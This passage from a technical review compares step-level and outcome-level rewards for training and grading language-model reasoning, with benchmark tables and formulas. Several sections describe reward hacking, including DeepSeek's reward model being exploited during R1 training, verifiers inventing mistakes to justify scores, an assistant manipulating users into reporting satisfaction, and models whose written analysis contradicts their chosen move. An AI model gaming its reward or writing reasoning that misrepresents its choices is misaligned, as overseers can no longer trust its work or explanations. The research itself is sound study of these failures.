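| How the model learned | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
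|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from human solutions barely changed the share of wrong answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind right ones. The model trained on final answers showed such faulty reasoning when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right number.

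The last two rows isolate the effect of the grader. The difference between them is tiny, and smaller than the disagreement between the raters who checked the steps. The 3.5% becomes 0.5% if a mistake counts only when both raters see it, and 6.5% if one rater is enough. The grader trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway, since its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a grader than working out the final answer by itself.

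Scores can also show when a model should not answer. When the system with the step-trained grader skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### PRM800K and harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) found a much larger benefit. The OpenAI team used models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and competition problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions ended in a wrong answer but had received high scores from the current grader, which must therefore have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

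For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Grader trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Grader trained on steps, product of scores | 78.2% |
| Grader trained on steps, minimum score | 77.6% |

The step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions. But the two graders had been trained on different sets of solutions, and the set for the grader trained on answers was about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using their large step grader in place of human labellers. They labelled the same solutions as right or wrong in three ways: step by step using the large grader, overall using the large grader, and overall using only the final answer.

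Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large grader's overall verdicts came second, ahead of the final-answer check, because the grader rejected solutions that reached the right number through bad reasoning. Step labels and overall verdicts differ only in whether they show where a solution went wrong.

Differences between the experiments probably explain why these results depart from the near-tie at DeepMind. Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained grader learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or some 680,000 solutions. Their step grader started from that grader's weights and was then trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, about a fiftieth of the number in PRM800K. In the OpenAI experiments, too, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The choice of problems also matters. On GSM8K a right answer nearly always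 comes from sound steps, so answer labels and step labels nearly always agree, while on MATH they disagree more often.

### Labels without human labellers

Human step labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with sampled continuations. A model writes eight continuations from each step. The step's "soft" label is the share that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. A solution with eight steps needs 64 continuations, which takes a lot of computation but costs less than hiring experts. Setlur and colleagues later used sampled continuations to give steps credit.

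From 256 solutions per problem by a LLaMA-2 model with 70 billion weights, the resulting grader picked a correct one for 44.5% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also beat a grader trained on PRM800K on these solutions. Math-Shepherd attributes this to having four times as much data and to the PRM800K labels describing GPT-4's solutions rather than LLaMA's.

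However, the labels reflect a step's chance of leading to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution to the baker's problem begins 4 × 12 = 46. A continuation can still reach 18 by correcting the product or by making a second mistake that cancels the first. If one continuation in ten does so, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, in which case the wrong step gets the label "correct". On a hard problem, only one continuation in twenty might succeed after a correct step. Then all eight fail 66% of the time, and the correct step gets the label "wrong".

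Math-Shepherd checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that its hard labels, which mark a step as correct if any continuation from it reaches the right answer, were accurate 86% of the time with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations because a wrong step had more chances to reach the right answer. This check is also easiest to run on GSM8K.

### Finding the first mistake

Best-of-N selection is a poor test of whether a grader finds mistakes, because choosing a right answer with wrong reasoning counts as a success. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this ability directly with 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The grader must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics supplied the reference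 labels, and the team dropped about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. Some labels on the hardest problems may still be wrong.

The score, called F1, combines the accuracy a on solutions with errors and the accuracy b on correct solutions:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A grader that approves every solution recognises all the correct ones but locates no errors, so its F1 is 0. On Omni-MATH, one grader recognised 95% of the correct solutions but located only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

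The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Labels from continuations depend on right answers indicating right steps, so they become less reliable on the problems for which human labels cost the most.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the consequences. The Qwen researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels and tested each grader in two ways:

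| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judgements by a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data, while Qwen's continuation labels gave the best selection. But all four graders did worse at selection than a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Scores from continuation labels also shouldn't be multiplied together, because each one already estimates how the whole solution will end. For these graders, the last step's score alone worked better than the product or the minimum of the step scores.

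Developers who tune a step grader to select among solutions may end up with one that mostly grades final answers. Several publicly available graders gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step, which contains the answer, more than 40% of the time.

To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the 72-billion-parameter judge placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet a grader trained on the rest scored at least as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels alone. With a larger dataset filtered the same way, a 7-billion-parameter grader reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and a 72-billion-parameter grader reached 78.3. An outcome grader of the larger size scored only 38.9. Step scores added very little to selecting correct answers in this comparison, where the larger step grader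 scored 69.3 and the outcome grader 68.9.

### Graders that reason before judging

The graders described so far produce a score without writing anything first. A chain of thought lets a model redo a doubtful multiplication or test a claimed identity on an example before judging a step. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that general models with a simple prompt could do better than graders trained for the job. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, had an F1 of 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini had 87.9, while the best grader trained on continuation labels or similar automatic data had 42.1. Developers then trained graders to write out their reasoning, but this training still used step labels or explanations from stronger models.

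In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues introduced TIPS, a method for training a grader without step labels in the training data, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The grader reads a solution, writes a chain of thought, labels every step and then predicts whether the answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes all the text in successful attempts more likely, including the unchecked step labels. The idea is that checking steps carefully leads to better predictions and therefore more reward.

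The training data was 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each marked only as right or wrong:

| Grader | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompt only | 60.3 |
| Qwen's 72-billion step grader | 78.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompt only | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompt only | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after TIPS | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompt only | 87.9 |

The gain from training depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues trained a sister model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its score rose 13.9 points if it reasoned before giving labels, but only 0.7 if it gave labels alone. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the same model's score on a 2026 competition but lowered its ProcessBench score by a point. In a human check of 60 cases, the trained Instruct grader found the first error in 47 and correctly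 explained it in 38 of those.

Fan and colleagues support the idea with an inequality. Let Z be the chain of thought, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, R what the model knows before it reasons, and P the share of wrong predictions. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus a penalty for wrong predictions and minus the uncertainty that would remain if someone knew which steps were correct. Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss (1 bit), the grader errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing which steps are correct fully determines the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. This is a modest guarantee, since locating an error among eight equally likely steps takes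 3 bits. It also applies only to the reasoning, not to the labels the grader prints afterwards, so the evidence for TIPS is mainly experimental.

These results refute the claim that a strong step grader needs step labels of its own, at least in mathematics, but they don't show that every model can become one without them. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, predictions of the outcome kept improving while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had learned to predict failure without locating the mistake. A version of the same model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's chains of thought improved on both measures. The reward also doesn't encourage a model to detect a wrong step in a solution whose answer is right.

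*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), from the same month, concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. In its comparison, a Qwen grader trained with large-scale step supervision did best, and one trained on automatically inferred labels did very badly. The most likely explanation for the conflicting findings is that step labels matter most for graders that output a score without reasoning first. Fan and colleagues also found that outcome rewards barely helped such graders.

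After training, the TIPS grader detected errors much better but was only slightly better at selecting solutions. When choosing from eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 73.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.8 before training and 67.8 for a majority vote. Perfect selection would have scored 78.1.

### Outside mathematics

Step graders trained on mathematics also work in neighbouring subjects. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on 234 questions from recent exams, including physics and chemistry, by having it choose one of 100 solutions to each question. Its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. On chemistry alone, the figures were 80.0%, 68.9% and 71.7% respectively. However, all of these questions have short, definite answers and mostly require calculation.

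Researchers have also built tests for other fields. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, lists Big-Bench Mistake, which covers logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, which includes medicine, biology and code. Agents are harder to grade because their steps are actions, such as searches and calls to other programs. Fan and colleagues trained separate graders on about 2,900 records of agents at work. The share of cases in which the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model identified the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. An agent often fails because it never looked something up, so no recorded step is clearly wrong.

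Uesato and colleagues raised a related problem in 2022. In mathematics, bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, so a grader trained on outcomes also learns something about steps. In other domains, a bad step may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. A grader trained on outcome labels would then learn to give the manipulation high scores, and only judging the steps directly could correct this.

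### Choosing from hundreds of solutions

Sampling more solutions helps most on problems that the generator rarely solves. In Lightman and colleagues' test, the generator solved one trigonometry problem in 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, 1,860 attempts have about an 84% chance of including at least one correct solution, and their step grader picked a correct one.

A larger sample also contains more mistakes that the grader misses. Suppose one attempt in 200 is wrong but scores higher than every correct solution. The chance of drawing at least one such attempt is 4% with 8 attempts and 72% with 256. Easy problems yield plenty of correct solutions from the start, so further sampling mainly adds this risk. Lightman and colleagues saw the effect in their answer-trained grader, whose accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems slipped as the number of solutions grew. Their step grader kept its accuracy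 on the same solutions, although it still made some mistakes. For example, it approved a solution that gave a sequence's period as 12 terms when it was 10.

The size of the grader also affects accuracy. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, graders with 70 billion parameters improved as the number of solutions they graded rose to 256, while those with 7 billion got worse. Using a small grader on a large model's solutions gave lower accuracy than a majority vote.

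A grader can also fall behind when the generator improves. Math-Shepherd's step grader initially beat a majority vote on Mistral-7B's MATH solutions, by 37.3% to 35.1%. The researchers then trained Mistral further, using step scores as a reward. Afterward, the majority vote reached 42.3% on MATH and the grader's choices only 41.1%, though the grader still led by one point on GSM8K. The researchers think the original grader was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

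## Rewarding steps or only final answers in reinforcement learning

When a step grader only picks among finished solutions, each of its mistakes affects at most one answer. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on the scores, so if the grader scores a bad step too highly, the model can learn to repeat that step. Developers have to weigh the extra detail in step scores against the reliability of checking the final answer.

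### Comparing attempts within a group

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward from a partly written solution. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and its predictions are hard to get right. GRPO drops this second model and instead compares several attempts at the same question.

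Suppose a model writes G attempts, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. Attempt i then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Other groups of eight work out like this:

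| Right attempts | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push, while a group with no successes gives no signal at all. Training then raises the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL.

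ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function limits this ratio. If ε is 0.2, an attempt with a positive advantage stops contributing once it is 20% more likely, which prevents one lucky group from changing the model too much. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek team set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because low values cut off the updates for many tokens. The KL term penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

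Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model answers the baker's problem by writing 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 30 = 28, and its group has two successes, both steps get an advantage of −0.58, although only the subtraction is wrong.

### A large gain from checking answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, shows how much a model can learn from rewards that don't depend on the content of its reasoning. Its developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

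Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. The chains of thought grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

*DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but went through more conventional training:

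| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 |

R1-Zero did much better on contest problems and science questions, but much worse at editing code and following instructions. R1 had further fine-tuning and other rewards, which raised the code-editing score to 53.3 and the instruction-following score to 83.3.

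The result also depended on the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copied chains of thought, the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model and so could not have been trained on such a model's reasoning. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version, a much smaller gain than V3-Base's.

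R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that a large gain doesn't require step grading.

### Why the DeepSeek team gave up on step graders

The team tried process reward models and gives three reasons for setting them aside. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

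Long chains of thought make labelling even harder. A model may write something false, notice the mistake ten lines later and correct it. Penalising the false line could discourage the model from exploring, but ignoring it would defeat the purpose of the grader. The DeepSeek team makes a similar point about PPO's second model, which has to predict the reward from text that the solution may later contradict.

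The team found step graders useful for ranking finished answers, but thought that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. It published no scores from these attempts and cautioned that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. R1-Zero therefore shows that answer rewards can be enough, but good step rewards might still have helped.

### Giving each step its own credit

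The correct multiplication that GRPO penalised illustrates an argument for step rewards. If one mistake makes a 50-step solution fail, rewarding only the final answer can make the model less likely to produce the other 49 steps too. This partly averages out over many attempts, because good steps also occur in successful solutions, but that takes a lot of data.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) includes a version of GRPO for step scores. A process reward model scores every step, and GRPO normalizes the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, +1 and −2, their tokens get advantages of 0, −1 and −2. The bad step is penalized most, but the good step before it is penalized too. Adding up scores also gives the model an incentive to write more steps, since each one that scores above average raises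 the total.

Rewarding progress avoids this. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues use a step's advantage, the change in the chance of success, as its reward. Restating the question is correct but earns nothing, because the chance stays the same. If Q₀ is the chance of success at the start and Qₙ the chance after the last step, the rewards add up to

(Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁) = Qₙ − Q₀.

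The total depends only on where the solution starts and ends, so padding gains nothing if the estimates are accurate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, tested a related form of credit. Their method, AttnRL, has a model write several solutions and then write new continuations from chosen points, which produces a tree. The value V of a step is the same as Math-Shepherd's soft label, the share of continuations that succeed. The advantage of a step is

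[(V − V at the start) + (V − V at the previous branch)] / √(number of continuations below it).

Suppose half of all continuations for the baker's problem succeed, including three of the four that follow the step 4 × 12 = 48. That step then receives a reward of (0.25 + 0.25)/√4, or +0.25. A wrong subtraction at the end has a value of 0 and receives (−0.5 − 0.75)/1, or −1.25. Because these rewards are calculated from success rates, there is no learned grader for the model to exploit.

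Writing continuations is expensive, and AttnRL tries to choose good places for them. It looks for steps to which later text pays strong attention, since these often contain plans or checks, and branches at the earliest ones. It also skips problems that are probably too easy. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 49.7 | 66.0 |
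| GRPO with answer rewards | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| AttnRL | 57.2 | 68.7 |

AttnRL beat GRPO by about two points at both model sizes. Not all of this gain comes from step credit, because AttnRL also changes which problems and starting points the model practises on. TreeRL, an earlier method with the same formula for credit, scored 66.9 with the larger model, only 0.6 points above GRPO.

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, gets step rewards without extra continuations. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives them from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on new attempts. The reward model is itself a language model. Its score for a whole solution is the sum over all tokens of

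β × log( probability from the reward model / probability from a fixed reference model ).

Training raises this sum for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the score is a sum, each token's term can serve as its reward. With β set to 1, a step whose probability rises from 0.6 under the reference model to 0.9 under the reward model gets a reward of log 1.5, or +0.41. A step whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets log 0.25, or −1.39. Regular updates should help the reward model keep up with the model in training, which Math-Shepherd's fixed grader failed to do. But an outcome label constrains only the total, so the penalty for a wrong solution may not fall on the step that contains the error.

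### How much information the outcome contains

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) respond to the case for step rewards with a theoretical argument that learning from outcomes needs less additional data than it seems to.

The usual worry is coverage, meaning whether the data contains what a better model would do. Suppose a better model is twice as likely to take each step of a ten-step solution as the model that produced the data. It is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to write the complete solution. If learning from outcomes required good coverage of complete solutions, the data needed could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

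The theorem shows that this isn't necessary. If the data covers the individual situations and choices that the better model would meet, learning from outcome feedback needs more data than learning from step feedback by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function, which measures how much a choice changes the expected outcome, can serve as an ideal step reward. This supports rewarding progress and means that a developer can construct step rewards from outcomes.

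A polynomial factor can still be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step solution would need 400 times as much data. The theorem also concerns the number of examples, not the computation needed to learn from them.

The coverage assumption is hard to meet for language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so data about one sequence helps with the others. For a language model, the situation is normally all the text so far, and two solutions share it only while their wording is identical. Covering the late situations is therefore almost the same as covering complete solutions. The theorem weakens the claim that outcome feedback is fundamentally inferior, but a developer can't use it to predict which reward will work better with a given budget.

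### Checking steps with a program

Some steps can be checked by a program as reliably as final answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared such checks with answer rewards on GSM8K. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a human-written solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the human one. They also read the reasoning on 45 questions more closely:

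| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the human solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

Step rewards raised accuracy by ten points. The gain is less surprising given that the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so step rewards partly reward the correct answer too. Step rewards also use full human solutions, which contain more information than a final number.

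Step-only rewards led to less valid reasoning in Palandye and colleagues' measurements, although their abstract says the opposite. The step-only model wrote the longest solutions and often contradicted itself. Adding a small answer reward removed most of these problems, but a larger one wasn't always better. An even split scored 57.4%, while 90% answer reward scored 49.3%, below answer rewards alone. The exact order may be partly chance, because they tested one small model and reported one score per mixture.

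Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found that rewarding steps had almost no effect on accuracy but a large effect on reasoning. Most of their experiments used chess, where a strong chess program can check many claims about a position. They first fine-tuned models to analyse three candidate moves in a fixed format, stating whether each move captures a piece, how likely it is to win and how play might continue. A simple program could then extract and check each claim. During reinforcement learning, the claims that the model got wrong most often counted for more.

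They ran a smaller test on GSM8K, with checks on the arithmetic and on whether the answer followed from the reasoning:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | Answer reward and checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: move fits the model's own analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: best move found | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
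| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: move fits the model's own analysis | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: correct answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: correct arithmetic claims | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: answer fits the reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

When the Llama model was rewarded only for its final answers, its chosen move contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. It found good moves without following the analysis, which had become largely irrelevant to its choice. The analysis is therefore misleading as an explanation of why a move is good, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the move.

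The two studies used models of similar size on GSM8K, but step rewards raised accuracy in only one. With answer rewards, Kim and colleagues' newer model reached 76% and Palandye and colleagues' model reached 54%. Step rewards may improve accuracy mainly when a model learns little from answer rewards alone.

A language model can also judge reasoning. Kim and colleagues argue that judges cost more than program checks and make the reward noisier. They used three judges, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to grade the chess explanations after training. The judges compared two versions of Qwen3-8B with equal accuracy, and gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the one that learned with checked claims and 2.6 to the one that learned from answers alone. The second version had also skipped the fine-tuning on a fixed format, so the format may explain part of the difference. No model in the study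 learned from a judge's scores, so the study doesn't show whether program checks make a better reward than judges do.

Program-based checks work only for tasks with intermediate facts to check. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes applying them to agents. A separate checker for each field scores the agent's intermediate products, which earn a reward even if the agent never submits a valid final answer. A group of failed attempts could still provide a training signal.

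### When a higher reward means worse work

Reward hacking means that a model earns a higher reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. GRPO can amplify such a flaw quickly. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong but the grader approves one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one. Training then makes similar attempts more likely, and the grader approves those too.

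The DeepSeek team saw reward hacking while training R1. For general requests, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge which answer was more helpful. As training continued, the reward from this model rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, the team therefore used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. For reasoning tasks, it used rewards from programs or from a language model that compared a short answer with a known correct one.

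According to *VeriGate* (2026), step rewards are more detailed, but a learned grader can be biased or badly calibrated, whereas a trustworthy answer check is hard to exploit. One way to combine them is to use the answer check to decide whether the step score counts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so a model gets no reward for persuasive reasoning if its program fails.

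Rewarding only final answers also reinforces lucky guesses and shortcuts. In Kim and colleagues' chess experiments, training on answer rewards reduced the average number of different moves Qwen3-8B analysed per position from 2.20 to 1.65. The model still filled in all three candidate slots, but repeated the same move.

A grader that saw the reasoning could penalise such shortcuts, but training would then also reward the model for writing whatever reasoning the grader scores highly. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so they cannot reward individual reasoning steps.

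### Grading a whole proof

Answer checks are no use for proofs, where the reasoning is the result. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs and then used it as the reward for a model that writes them. The DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts:

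- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The grader, called a verifier, lists any problems it finds and then gives a score. If its output follows the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's. For example, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof receives a reward of 0.5.

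When a proof deserves 0, the verifier can earn this reward in full by giving 0 and inventing a mistake to justify it. The researchers therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that an invented mistake no longer earned the full reward. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier had been trained to increase this rating, part of the rise may not reflect better analyses.

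The proof writer has to grade its own work too. After each proof, it writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives itself a score. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis).

Assuming a well-written analysis, this gives:

| Verifier's score for the proof | The model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
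| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model receives more reward for marking a failed proof as wrong than for marking it as correct, and far more than either for producing a correct proof. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix mistakes before finishing.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the verifier needed new training data. The researchers automated the labels in three steps:

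1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem holds up, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

Repetition helps because one analysis can easily miss a subtle mistake. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding it, 64 analyses will find it at least once about 96% of the time. They are not fully independent, though, since they come from the same model and may share a blind spot. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely, and spot checks showed that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. One of the DeepSeek team's earlier objections to learned graders was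 that they need retraining. The team now accepts that need and automates the work.

The system judges the reasoning but gives one score to the whole proof instead of scoring each step. One reason, suggested by the rubric, is that a proof can fail without containing a wrong step. Suppose someone claims that n² + n is even for every whole number n but proves it only for even n. Every line is true, but the proof fails because it leaves out the odd numbers. A grader checking each step would find no error, while one reading the whole proof would notice the missing case. The written analysis can still point to a faulty line, so the model gets some of the detail of step feedback without anyone having to define a step.

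The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier.

These results depend on a great deal of computation after training. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a new version for every pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, which allows for more than 8,000 revisions per problem, and stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The Putnam score therefore measures the trained model together with a long search, and Shao and colleagues don't separate their contributions.

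## How the techniques work together

Most strong models combine generated text, rewards and written reasoning, but their developers rarely publish scores that show how much each technique contributes. The gains might simply add up, or each technique might make the others more effective.

### Measuring whether two techniques reinforce each other

Two techniques reinforce each other if the gain from using both exceeds the sum of their separate gains. Measuring this takes four training runs: one with neither technique, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. If S is the score, then

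interaction = S(both) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither).

A positive result means that the techniques reinforce each other, zero means that their gains are additive, and a negative result means that their gains partly overlap.

The verdict can depend on the scale. Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are a common alternative to percentage points because they stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. Two invented cases come out in opposite ways:

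| Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction in percentage points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 25% | +7 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 97% | −3 | +0.47 |

In the first case, adding the percentage-point gains predicts a score of 18%, so a score of 25% suggests that the techniques reinforce each other. But each technique alone multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4, and if these effects multiplied when combined, the score would be 38%, well above 25%. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more problems a model will solve, while log-odds are often better for comparing gains near the bottom or top of a benchmark.

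If technique B leaves the score unchanged or lowers it by itself, but raises it when added to technique A, the interaction is positive on any scale where a higher score counts as better.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

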